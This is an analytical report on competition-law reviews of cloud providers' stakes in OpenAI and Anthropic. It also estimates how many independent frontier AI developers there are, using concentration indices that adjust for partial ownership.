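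A cloud provider with ten times a competitor's compute could still fall behind if the competitor had much more efficient unpublished training methods. Magic says that its private recipe matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. Microsoft is better placed than Amazon in this respect, because its licence gave it rights to OpenAI's confidential methods. But if Magic's claim is correct, a small team can find such methods without a partner.

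A licence also does not include what OpenAI learns from its users. When a programmer rejects an agent's change or rewrites half of it, the agent's developer learns where the model fails on real work. Microsoft can collect some of this information through GitHub Copilot, and it learns more about its own models each time it uses one in a product in place of OpenAI's. Amazon has its own businesses, from retail to chip design, which supplied the private tasks in the table. But neither company has a leading AI product built mainly on its own model.

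Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute. But Amazon can't rent out the chips that its own researchers use. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a run like MAI-Base-2 costs about $73 million in lost rent, which Amazon or Microsoft could ignore. Using as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost about $30 billion a year in lost rent. OpenAI has revenue from ChatGPT to help cover a cost of that size, but Amazon or Microsoft would have to give up the rent before it knew whether customers wanted its model.

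## What have competition authorities found?

Competition authorities in the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union have looked into the cloud providers' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of the reviews described here led to an order to change a deal. In most cases the authority decided only that merger law did not apply, though headlines often said it had "cleared" the deal. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI, but Microsoft had held some influence since 2019, and by the time the CMA investigated it was too late to act on that.

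### Why merger law fits these deals badly

In a merger review, an authority assesses whether competition will suffer when one company takes control of another at a particular moment. In a compute-for-equity investment, by contrast, the cloud provider buys shares several times over some years and signs cloud contracts and licences along the way, and no single step is necessarily a takeover.

How much this matters depends on how the law defines control. The European Commission can review a deal only if the buyer gains the lasting ability to exercise "decisive influence". British law has a lower threshold, "material influence", which is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. An investor that can veto some of a company's plans may have material influence. The next level is "de facto control", the ability to determine that policy without owning a majority of the votes. According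 to the law firm Macfarlanes, moving up a level counts as a new merger.

The CMA also needs the deal to be large enough. When it reviewed Anthropic's deals, either the target had to have UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA has only four months after a deal is completed, or after the important facts become known, to refer it for an in-depth investigation.

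American law has a different gap, in its reporting rules. The agencies can challenge the purchase of even part of a company's shares without proving control, if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. But companies generally have to report share purchases in advance only if the shares carry votes, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic. In an earlier study, the FTC counted 616 deals that escaped reporting, made by five large technology companies between 2010 and 2019.

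### What FTC staff read

Despite the reporting gap, the FTC could investigate under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers without a merger or any suspicion of lawbreaking. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide their contracts, the strategic reasons behind them, senior managers' analyses of their effect on competition, and anything the companies had told other governments. The answers ran to September 2024.

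The FTC staff report of January 2025 is the best public source on the inner workings of the three partnerships. Because staff had to protect trade secrets, many of its findings refer only to "at least one" partnership, and readers usually cannot tell which.

Some providers had a right to advise the developer's management, and they used it to varying degrees. The investor Reid Hoffman also sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023.

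Some exclusivity terms were subtler than Microsoft's rights. In at least one partnership, the developer had to release new models on its partner's cloud as soon as it sold them directly, and could not reserve better models for its own customers. One provider also asked that prices, marketing and the commissions paid to the developer's sales staff be the same for sales through its cloud as for direct sales.

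The spending requirements were large compared with the investments. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, which had publicly invested $2.55 billion, and at least $4 billion with Amazon, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. Anthropic has since promised to spend $231 billion with the two companies. In return for their spending commitments, some developers got much larger discounts than the providers advertised.

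Some cloud providers gained access to their partners' confidential information. One provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. One had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another respondent called employees who worked inside the partner company "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Providers also learned what their partners' next data centres would need, which one of them compared to having a crystal ball.

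One of the internal documents shows that a provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete, which would eventually add a competitor. But another shows that executives at a provider agreed it made no sense to pay for generative AI twice, once through the partner and once in-house, which may have removed a competitor.

### The risks, and two dissents

FTC staff named three risks: a provider might restrict other developers' access to compute and talent, developers might find it too costly to leave their provider, and providers might use confidential information to build competing products. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that the partnerships can "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs, and reveal sensitive information".

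The first risk is a kind of foreclosure, which means shutting out competitors by controlling something they need. Staff found signs of crowding out. In 2023, one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing to train their models. A provider also complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that this led to "hoarding behavior". But any very large customer can crowd out small ones in a shortage, whether or not the supplier owns shares in it. These documents don't show that a provider turned start-ups away to protect its investment.

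Staff used public code as evidence of how long leaving a cloud provider can take. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019, and a change to its published code in December 2020 suggests that the move was still going on 17 months later.

The two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from its section on risks. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip that section "or read it with tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. His criticism has merit, because staff took no evidence from the start-ups, smaller clouds and customers that foreclosure would hurt, and they wrote that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope.

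In the same statement, though, Ferguson wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies do not "control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats", so he was not defending the deals. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought the findings deserved policymakers' attention and suggested further study of whether such contracts could restrict free speech. Ferguson became the FTC's chair within days, so the new leadership objected to the predictions rather than to the investigation.

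### Three British decisions

The CMA closed all three of its cases because the deals did not qualify for review, but the missing element differed.

| Partnership | Did the investor have enough control? | Was the deal large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic, September 2024 | Not decided | No, on both turnover and share of supply |
| Google–Anthropic, November 2024 | No material influence | Not on turnover; share of supply not decided |
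| Microsoft–OpenAI, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no step up to de facto control | Not decided |

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the partnership fell below its size thresholds. According to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA found no product of which the two companies together supplied at least a quarter. The CMA had some reason to consider Amazon's influence, because Amazon could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, had a right to be notified first of any potential change of control so that it could make a counteroffer.

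The technology trade association CCIA (2024) had argued against a review partly on the ground that the CMA had identified more than 300 competitors in foundation models (the large general-purpose models that include Claude and GPT). That number is not much help because most of those models were no substitute for Claude. Two months after the Amazon decision, the CMA described Claude and Google's Gemini as two of the world's leading models.

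The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) ruled out material influence by Google over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat. It had consultation rights, but so did other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also avoided depending on one company by using Amazon as its main cloud provider, selling Claude through several channels and raising money from many investors. The CMA read many internal documents and found a lot of contact between the two companies, mostly about technical matters, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

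Anthropic would now easily meet the turnover test, even though Parliament has since raised the threshold to £100 million (about $126 million at the exchange rate the CMA used). Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it would reach the threshold if just 0.2% came from British customers. A new review would still require a new acquisition of influence over Anthropic. Google's $10 billion share purchase in November 2026 could in principle be examined on that basis, but the CMA would probably decide the question of control in Google's favour again. The conditions on Google's promised funding give it more leverage over Anthropic than the CMA described in 2024, but Anthropic could now do without the money.

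### Microsoft and OpenAI: influence without control

The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Sam Altman. It wanted to know whether Microsoft's role in his return meant Microsoft now controlled OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of those events. Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the board after the firing, and its job offers were only one of the pressures that brought Altman back.

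The CMA then examined whether Microsoft could control OpenAI through money and governance, compute, or its licence to OpenAI's technology, and found strong influence in all three. Much of the detail is redacted, but one example was published. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The published text does not show whether Microsoft blocked it.

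OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it, but changed its account during the investigation. In September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used that position. By then OpenAI wanted more compute from other suppliers and needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, so it had an interest in describing Microsoft as powerful. But Microsoft itself accepted that it had held material influence since 2019, and the internal documents supported that.

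The CMA did not find that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, made a deal with Apple and launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. The main change was the end of Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity. Microsoft had announced this only six weeks before the decision, so an earlier decision might have been less favourable to it.

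The four-month limit prevented the CMA from reviewing the material influence itself. In 2019 the CMA had seen no reason to investigate, since AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. When Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the $10 billion investment in February 2023, the CMA concluded that Microsoft's level of influence had probably not changed since 2019. The partnership therefore grew from a research project into one of the most important in the industry without the CMA ever thinking it could usefully step in. This is a defect in the law that would apply to any partnership that starts small.

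The CMA wrote that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. Joel Bamford, its head of mergers, also warned that the decision concerned only jurisdiction, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* page shows that the formal inquiry opened one day before the decision, although the CMA had been gathering evidence for 15 months. Critics were suspicious, and Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The published reasoning does not rely on political considerations, but its redactions make it hard to check how close the decision was.

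The investigations may still have changed companies' behaviour. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and Reuters reported that it did so to stave off antitrust scrutiny.

### Germany and the European Commission

Germany's Bundeskartellamt announced in November 2023 that the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership was not subject to German merger control, because OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany when Microsoft first invested. It added that it would have to reexamine the partnership if Microsoft increased its influence.

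In January 2024 the European Commission asked whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under its merger rules. Its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said in June that the rules did not apply because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control over OpenAI. The Commission then turned to the deal's exclusivity terms, which it can examine under ordinary antitrust law without finding a change of control.

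### Google's AI stakes in the search case

American prosecutors came closest to undoing one of the investments, through a case about internet search. In August 2024, a federal court found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. That November, the Justice Department and a group of states proposed remedies that included forcing Google to sell its stakes in AI companies. They were concerned that AI chatbots might one day replace search engines, and that Google would then own part of its challengers.

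Anthropic, one of those challengers, objected in February 2025, telling the court that losing Google's investment could benefit OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, as Tech Monitor reports. In the filing, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), Anthropic argued that a forced sale would lower its market value and hurt its ability to develop products. It said this would strengthen much larger competitors, "creating the very injury to competition" that prosecutors wanted to cure.

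Within weeks, the Department of Justice dropped its proposal to make Google sell its AI investments. In a filing of 7 March 2025, it asked instead that Google be required to notify the government before making new ones (Department of Justice, 2025). It said that a ban could "cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025). Godoy (2025) reported in *US drops bid to make Google sell AI investments in antitrust case* that the department and 38 state attorneys general still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser.

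Judge Amit Mehta refused to order that sale in September 2025. His remedy requires Google to share some search data with competitors and bars it from exclusive distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini app. It did not require Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, and Google has since invested much more in the company.

Anthropic's argument was plausible in early 2025, because a forced seller gets a poor price and a low price for existing shares makes it harder to sell new ones. The argument would be much less persuasive today. Before the listing, Google had supplied about $23 billion of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised, or roughly a sixth, and many other investors wanted shares.

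### From mergers to conduct

More recent inquiries have mostly looked at how the cloud providers behave, which does not require showing when control changed hands. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing and AI, and Ferguson continued it after becoming chair. In April 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Microsoft and Google with questions about their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, though the companies were not legally required to answer.

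In Britain, the CMA concluded a separate study of the cloud market in July 2025. It recommended an investigation into whether Amazon and Microsoft should have "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for their conduct. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a similar inquiry under the Digital Markets Act into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers", and aimed to finish in about a year. Regulators could use these powers to address practices such as making it hard for customers to switch clouds, but the powers would not by themselves affect who owns shares in a developer.

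The ownership question came up again when Anthropic went public in November 2026. In an interview at the time, reported by Lichtenberg, Khan repeated her warning about conflicts of interest. She had left the FTC by then, so her criticism did not signal new enforcement.

### Should authorities intervene?

One argument for intervention is that an investor with a small stake but a lot of influence can have more reason to foreclose competitors than a full owner would.

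Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in profit from customers of a rival cloud, who also spend $10 billion there on other services. The provider can stop the developer from selling on that cloud. It hopes that some customers will then move to its own cloud, where it keeps 30 cents of each dollar as profit. (The example ignores any model sales that move with them.)

| The provider's stake in the developer | Profit it gives up | Share of the $10 billion that must move for it to break even |
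|---|---|---|
| 25% | $250 million | 8.3% |
| 100% | $1 billion | 33.3% |

The CMA worried mainly that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models from competing clouds and makers of office software. A provider that owns a quarter of a developer's shares bears only a quarter of the developer's loss if it withholds the models from rivals. The worry has largely passed, because OpenAI can now sell on any cloud and Claude is on all three major clouds. No authority ordered these changes. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in a commercial negotiation, and new exclusive deals could bring the problem back.

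The providers still receive confidential information from partners whose models compete with their own, which is the better reason to act today. The AI Now Institute argues more broadly that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would keep their advantage even without exclusive deals, because they also control data and the software through which most businesses buy AI. That may be true, but it supports regulating the three companies generally, since selling their stakes would barely reduce that advantage.

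The providers argue against intervention on the grounds that their money created competition. An Amazon spokesperson said that the investment in Anthropic helps to "spur entry and competition in generative AI" (Jersey Evening Post, *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). History partly supports this. Google might have faced much weaker challengers without Microsoft's and Amazon's money, and blocking Microsoft's first investment in 2019 could easily have reduced the number of frontier developers.

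The argument does not justify every term of the deals. Microsoft's money helped OpenAI compete, but it is harder to see how Microsoft's right to keep OpenAI's products off other clouds did, except as a condition of getting that money. The argument also applies less well to Google's stake in Anthropic, because Google is an established company funding its own challenger. It has also weakened over time, because OpenAI and Anthropic can now raise tens of billions of dollars from investors that don't sell cloud services.

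Forced sales therefore look like a poor remedy. They would leave in place the supply contracts, which give the providers most of their leverage, and could hurt the developers if rushed. Narrower rules would address the documented problems with less risk. Authorities could require providers to keep partners' confidential data from their own model teams, limit new exclusivity terms, and require advance notice of large investments, even in non-voting shares. Notice matters most for partnerships that are still small, because the four months allowed under British law may run out before anybody knows that they are important.

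## How many independent frontier developers are there?

Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had models at or very near the best capability in December 2026. Four other American companies and several in China were training large models but were some way behind. Weighted by size, the seven American companies amount to about five equal competitors if they are all independent, but fewer than three if each cloud provider and its partners count as one. The tie between Google and Anthropic accounts for more than half of the difference.

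### Who is on the list?

Published lists of frontier developers all include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but differ on the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers those three plus Meta and SpaceXAI, the five companies that Epoch AI believes had the most compute. In a separate note on its method, Epoch AI (2026) says the leading Chinese laboratories belong on the list in principle, but it left them out because it knows the American industry better.

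The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, lists a different six companies. Its *Membership* page names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) shows a board member from each. Members must be able to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, so Amazon and Microsoft could have qualified by deploying other companies' models. Members also need a record of safety work and must choose to join, so SpaceXAI's absence is not evidence about the quality of its models. The longest list comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety and also includes Mistral of France and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

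Some commentators count only two. On 26 November, Parekh called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) described OpenAI as stuck in a "down-round trap", meaning that it might have to sell new shares for less than the last buyers paid. Pejic's two developers therefore seem to be Anthropic and Google.

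Capability scores support a list of three frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release in November, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Parekh's later scoreboard had both companies at 174. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, when the best score was 169. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called that the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

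The three-point gap is small but probably real. Epoch AI puts the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which also scored 166, at 99%. Google has since released a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested it on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They found it an impressive improvement, though "still overrated", and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first.

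The other four American companies are harder to classify. The best models from Amazon, Microsoft and Meta trail those of the leaders, and SpaceXAI is on the list mainly because of its compute. None of the four is at the frontier today, but each has enough chips to try to reach it, so a count of competitors should include them with small weights. The Chinese developers need to be treated separately because little is known about their compute.

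### Which share should the count use?

A capability score can determine which developers belong on the list, but it can't serve as a market share. The index has no natural zero, so a model that scores 174 is not 5% better than one that scores 166. Converting the scores into shares would wrongly make seven companies scoring between 150 and 174 look like almost equal competitors.

Revenue seems a better choice, because it shows what customers will pay for. Parekh put Anthropic's annualized revenue in late November at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Those two figures alone give an effective number (one divided by the HHI) of 2.0.

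However, the two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only the part that the provider passes on, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* points out. Cloud providers' fees came to at least $2.7 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. If they took the same proportion in November, Anthropic's revenue by OpenAI's method was about $68 billion, slightly below OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure also leaves out Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models on Azure, because Microsoft stopped sharing that revenue with OpenAI in April.

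Google's absence from the revenue count is a bigger problem than the accounting. Google puts Gemini into its search engine, phones, office software and cloud contracts, often without charging separately for it, so there is no good way to find out how much revenue Gemini brings in. If that revenue were equal to OpenAI's, the effective number would be 3.0 instead of 2.0. Revenue is therefore a poor basis for the count, even though it is the measure investors watch most closely.

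That leaves compute. It is an input and not a result, but it is measurable for companies with very different businesses. These are Epoch AI's estimates of what each developer used in December 2025 for research, training and serving its models:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
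| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

The effective number is 4.5. It drops to 3.1 if Anthropic counts as part of Google.

The wide intervals have only a modest effect on the effective number of developers. With the other companies at their medians, the number would be 4.1 if Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and 4.5 if it were at the bottom. In the second case, the remaining companies would be slightly less equal, but Google would make up less of the total.

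Much more importantly, the figures describe the compute a developer uses, not the compute it owns. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, so two of the three leaders would almost disappear from a count based on ownership.

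There are two other reasons for caution. A share of compute is partly a measure of popularity, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. The estimates are also a year old, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the new capacity the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months. Anthropic has since rented Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre that Epoch AI puts at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If nothing else in the table had changed, that lease would have cut SpaceXAI's share to 5%, raised Anthropic's to 24% and lowered the effective number from 4.5 to 4.2.

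### Counting each tie as a merger

Epoch AI has no estimate for Microsoft's or Amazon's own model teams, so the full set of ties needs invented shares. The ones below are illustrative. They roughly follow the compute table, with room made for Microsoft and Amazon and a lower weight for Meta because of its weak results:

- OpenAI 25%
- Google 25%
- Anthropic 20%
- Meta 10%
- SpaceXAI 10%
- Microsoft 5%
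- Amazon 5%

From here on, the HHI uses squared percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000 points.

| Which companies count as one | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI with Microsoft | 2,150 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon | 2,350 | 4.3 |
| OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Google | 3,150 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Google and Amazon | 3,600 | 2.8 |

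Even the market in the first row is highly concentrated under the current US merger guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, notes that the guidelines apply this label above 1,800 points. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, which the first three rows do not exceed.

Joining two companies adds twice the product of their shares to the HHI. For Anthropic and Google, that is 2 × 20 × 25 = 1,000 points. For Anthropic and Amazon it is only 200, even though Amazon owns slightly more of Anthropic than Google does. The ties that have received the most attention, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, therefore hardly affect the number of developers, because Microsoft and Amazon have small shares as developers. If Amazon's next model caught up with the leaders and its share rose to 20%, its tie with Anthropic would add 800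 points, four times as many, under the same contracts.

A useful count of independent developers has to give a 6% stake less weight than a merger. Amazon owns about 6% of OpenAI as well as a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns some of both. If every stake counted as a merger, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be a single firm with 80% of the market, and the effective number of developers would be 1.5. That result is absurd, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely for the same customers.

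### Counting part-ownership

Two economists worked out how to do this a quarter of a century ago. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, separated an owner's financial interest in a company from its control over that company, and adjusted the HHI for both. The modified HHI adds a term for every pair of competitors:

modified HHI = HHI + the sum, over every pair, of (w₁₂ + w₂₁) × s₁ × s₂

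Here s₁ and s₂ are the two companies' market shares. The weight w₁₂ is how much the people who control company 1 value a dollar of company 2's profit relative to a dollar of company 1's profit, and w₂₁ is the same with the companies swapped. If the companies are unconnected, both weights are zero and the formula gives the ordinary HHI. If they merge, both weights are one and the formula adds 2 × s₁ × s₂ to that, as in the table above.

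Now take a silent stake, which is one that brings profit but no influence. Suppose company 1 owns a fraction β of company 2. For each dollar that company 2 earns, company 1's owners get β, so w₁₂ = β. The people who run company 2 have no reason to care about company 1, so w₂₁ = 0. The stake adds

β × s₁ × s₂

Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic adds 0.134 × 25 × 20 = 67 points to the base of 1,900, which lowers the effective number of developers from 5.3 to 5.1.

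For comparison, the US guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. Google's stake would stay under that level as long as it gives Google no influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's non-voting shares and founder control were meant to achieve roughly that.

The same method works for the other stakes. Treating all of them as silent, and using Siegler's estimates for OpenAI and for Microsoft's stake in Anthropic:

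| Owner and developer | Stake | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | 67 |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 23% | 29 |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% | 15 |
| Amazon in OpenAI | 6% | 8 |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | 1.3% | 1 |

Together they add about 120 points and bring the effective number to 5.0. Microsoft bought more of Anthropic at the November listing, but a slightly larger stake would hardly change the total. On this reading, all the cloud providers' shares in OpenAI and Anthropic together reduce the effective number by about a third of a developer.

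This is a minimum, because some of the stakes come with influence over the developer. Britain's competition authority found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Google's conditional funding and supply of chips might also lead Anthropic's managers to give a little weight to Google's interests. If they valued a dollar of Google's profit at 20 cents of Anthropic's, that would add another 100 points, and the effective number would be 4.8. For the tie to add as many points as a merger, they would have to value a dollar of Google's profit at about $1.87 of Anthropic's, which no reasonable manager would do voluntarily.

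### Why control with a small stake scores worse than a merger

If Google did control Anthropic, the result would be very different. Suppose Google kept its 13.4% but could make every decision at Anthropic. It would still get only 13.4 cents of each dollar Anthropic earned, and a whole dollar of each dollar Google earned. From the point of view of whoever ran Anthropic, a dollar for Google would be worth as much as 1/0.134, or $7.46, for Anthropic. So w₂₁ = 1/β, and the stake adds

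(β + 1/β) × s₁ × s₂

With these numbers, that is (0.134 + 7.46) × 500, or about 3,800 points.

| Google's position in Anthropic | Points added | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | 5.3 |
| 13.4% and no influence | 67 | 5.1 |
| Full merger | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 13.4% and complete control | About 3,800 | 1.8 |

A part-owner that controls a company bears only part of any loss it causes that company, as when a provider keeps a developer's models off rival clouds. Suppose that raising Claude's prices would drive customers away and cost Anthropic $500 million in profit, but some of those customers would move to Gemini and bring Google $100 million. A full owner of both companies would lose a combined $400 million, so it would leave the prices alone. With 13.4% of Anthropic and complete control of it, Google would raise the prices, because it would lose $67 million on its shares and gain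 $100 million on Gemini. Anthropic's other shareholders would bear the remaining $433 million. In an extreme case, the controlling company could profit most by withdrawing its rival's product from the market.

The formula exaggerates in such cases. If Google had complete control with only 5% of the shares, the modified HHI would be above 11,900, which is higher than a monopoly's score. The effective number of developers would be 0.8, though there can't be fewer than one. The calculation assumes that market shares stay constant, but the incentives it describes would quickly change them. It also assumes that the other shareholders tolerate being exploited. They could sue, since American company law generally requires a controlling shareholder to treat the minority fairly.

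Even without the exaggeration, the danger in a deal like Google's comes from control, and that danger is greater when the investor has paid for a smaller stake. If Google or Amazon ever gained real power over Anthropic's decisions, for instance by rescuing it in a downturn, customers would be safer if the investor also had to buy a large part of the company.

### What economists dispute

Nobody has a reliable way to measure the weights. *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), a New York State Bar Association slide deck, says that lawyers and economists know how to analyse such stakes in theory but do not know very well how to measure control. In Anthropic's case, the result ranges from 67 points assuming no influence to 3,800 assuming complete control. The choice of assumption therefore determines the result, and the formula only makes that assumption explicit.

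O'Brien later criticized how others used his measure. In 2015 the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu applied it to American airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same few investment funds, and concluded that this common ownership had raised fares. Their study started a long debate, and later work on the same industry, some of it by O'Brien, found no such effect. In Competition Policy International (2019), he argued that the empirical work behind the debate was "not well tethered to economic theory". In his view, it was still unsettled how ownership turns into control.

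The modified HHI can change even when ownership doesn't, because it is calculated from market shares, which change for many reasons. Suppose Anthropic releases a much better model and its share rises from 20% to 30%, while Google stays at 25%. The term for Google's silent stake rises from 67 to 101 points, although nobody has bought or sold any stock. If Anthropic then raised its prices because its model was better, a careless researcher would see higher prices alongside more "common ownership" and wrongly attribute the increase to the investors.

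This dispute casts less doubt on the argument about Google and Anthropic than on the one about airlines. An investment fund that owns 5% of several airlines doesn't set fares, and it is unclear how it would tell the airlines to compete less aggressively. Google sets Gemini's prices itself, and it gets 13.4 cents of each dollar of profit that Anthropic makes. The silent-stake formula assumes only that Google's managers take this into account when they set prices. They may not for a stake that small, and no study of AI prices has settled the question.

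But the airline argument may soon apply more directly. Now that Anthropic is listed, large investment funds can buy its shares, and the same funds already own parts of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. They won't be able to outvote Anthropic's founders, but their votes at the other three companies count as usual.

### Investors with stakes in both leaders

The formula handles Amazon badly. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and about 6% of OpenAI. Its more important interest is in how those two compete with each other, and its own 5% share as a developer is irrelevant to that competition.

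Suppose Anthropic wins a big customer from OpenAI by cutting its price. OpenAI loses $100 million of profit, but Anthropic gains only $40 million because it charges less. Amazon's share of OpenAI's loss is $6 million, and its share of Anthropic's gain is $5.8 million. As a shareholder, Amazon would be slightly better off if Anthropic had not competed for the customer, whereas an investor that held shares only in Anthropic would gain. Amazon may also gain or lose on cloud sales.

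How many points this adds depends entirely on what one assumes about control. If Amazon has no say at either company, then neither company's managers have any reason to care about the other's profits, and the tie between OpenAI and Anthropic adds nothing. Common-ownership studies often assume instead that each shareholder's influence is proportional to its shares. If all of Anthropic's other shareholders were tiny and owned no part of OpenAI, that assumption would make Anthropic's managers value a dollar of OpenAI's profit at 0.06/0.146, or 41 cents. The result is

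0.41 × 20 × 25 = 205 points

from Anthropic's side alone. That is three times the effect of Google's silent stake, and it comes from a shareholder without a vote. Since Anthropic's founders control the general vote, zero is much closer to the truth.

Amazon could still act on its preference by choosing which customers get its new data centres. It could also learn things from one developer that would interest the other. Overlapping stakes therefore deserve separate scrutiny, particularly of who sees confidential information, and it would be a mistake to rely on an index that can give any value between 0 and 205.

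Microsoft and Nvidia also have stakes in both leaders. Siegler put Nvidia's at about 4% of OpenAI and 2.6% of Anthropic in early 2026. Microsoft owns 23% of OpenAI but owned 1.3% of Anthropic at that time, so as a shareholder it has more to gain from OpenAI's success. Google owns none of OpenAI, by Siegler's estimate, and SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic.

### Dependence that the index leaves out

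Neither version of the HHI accounts for who supplies whom. In the earlier example of a $300 million customer, a provider that lost the sale to its partner still received $110 million from the marketplace fee and compute rent, but only $13.5 million from its shares. The modified HHI therefore captures only the shareholding, which is the smallest of the three ties.

When a developer rents compute from a competitor, its share of compute can rise even as it becomes more vulnerable. The lease of Colossus 1 increased Anthropic's share and reduced SpaceXAI's, but it left Anthropic relying on a rival for capacity it could later lose at short notice.

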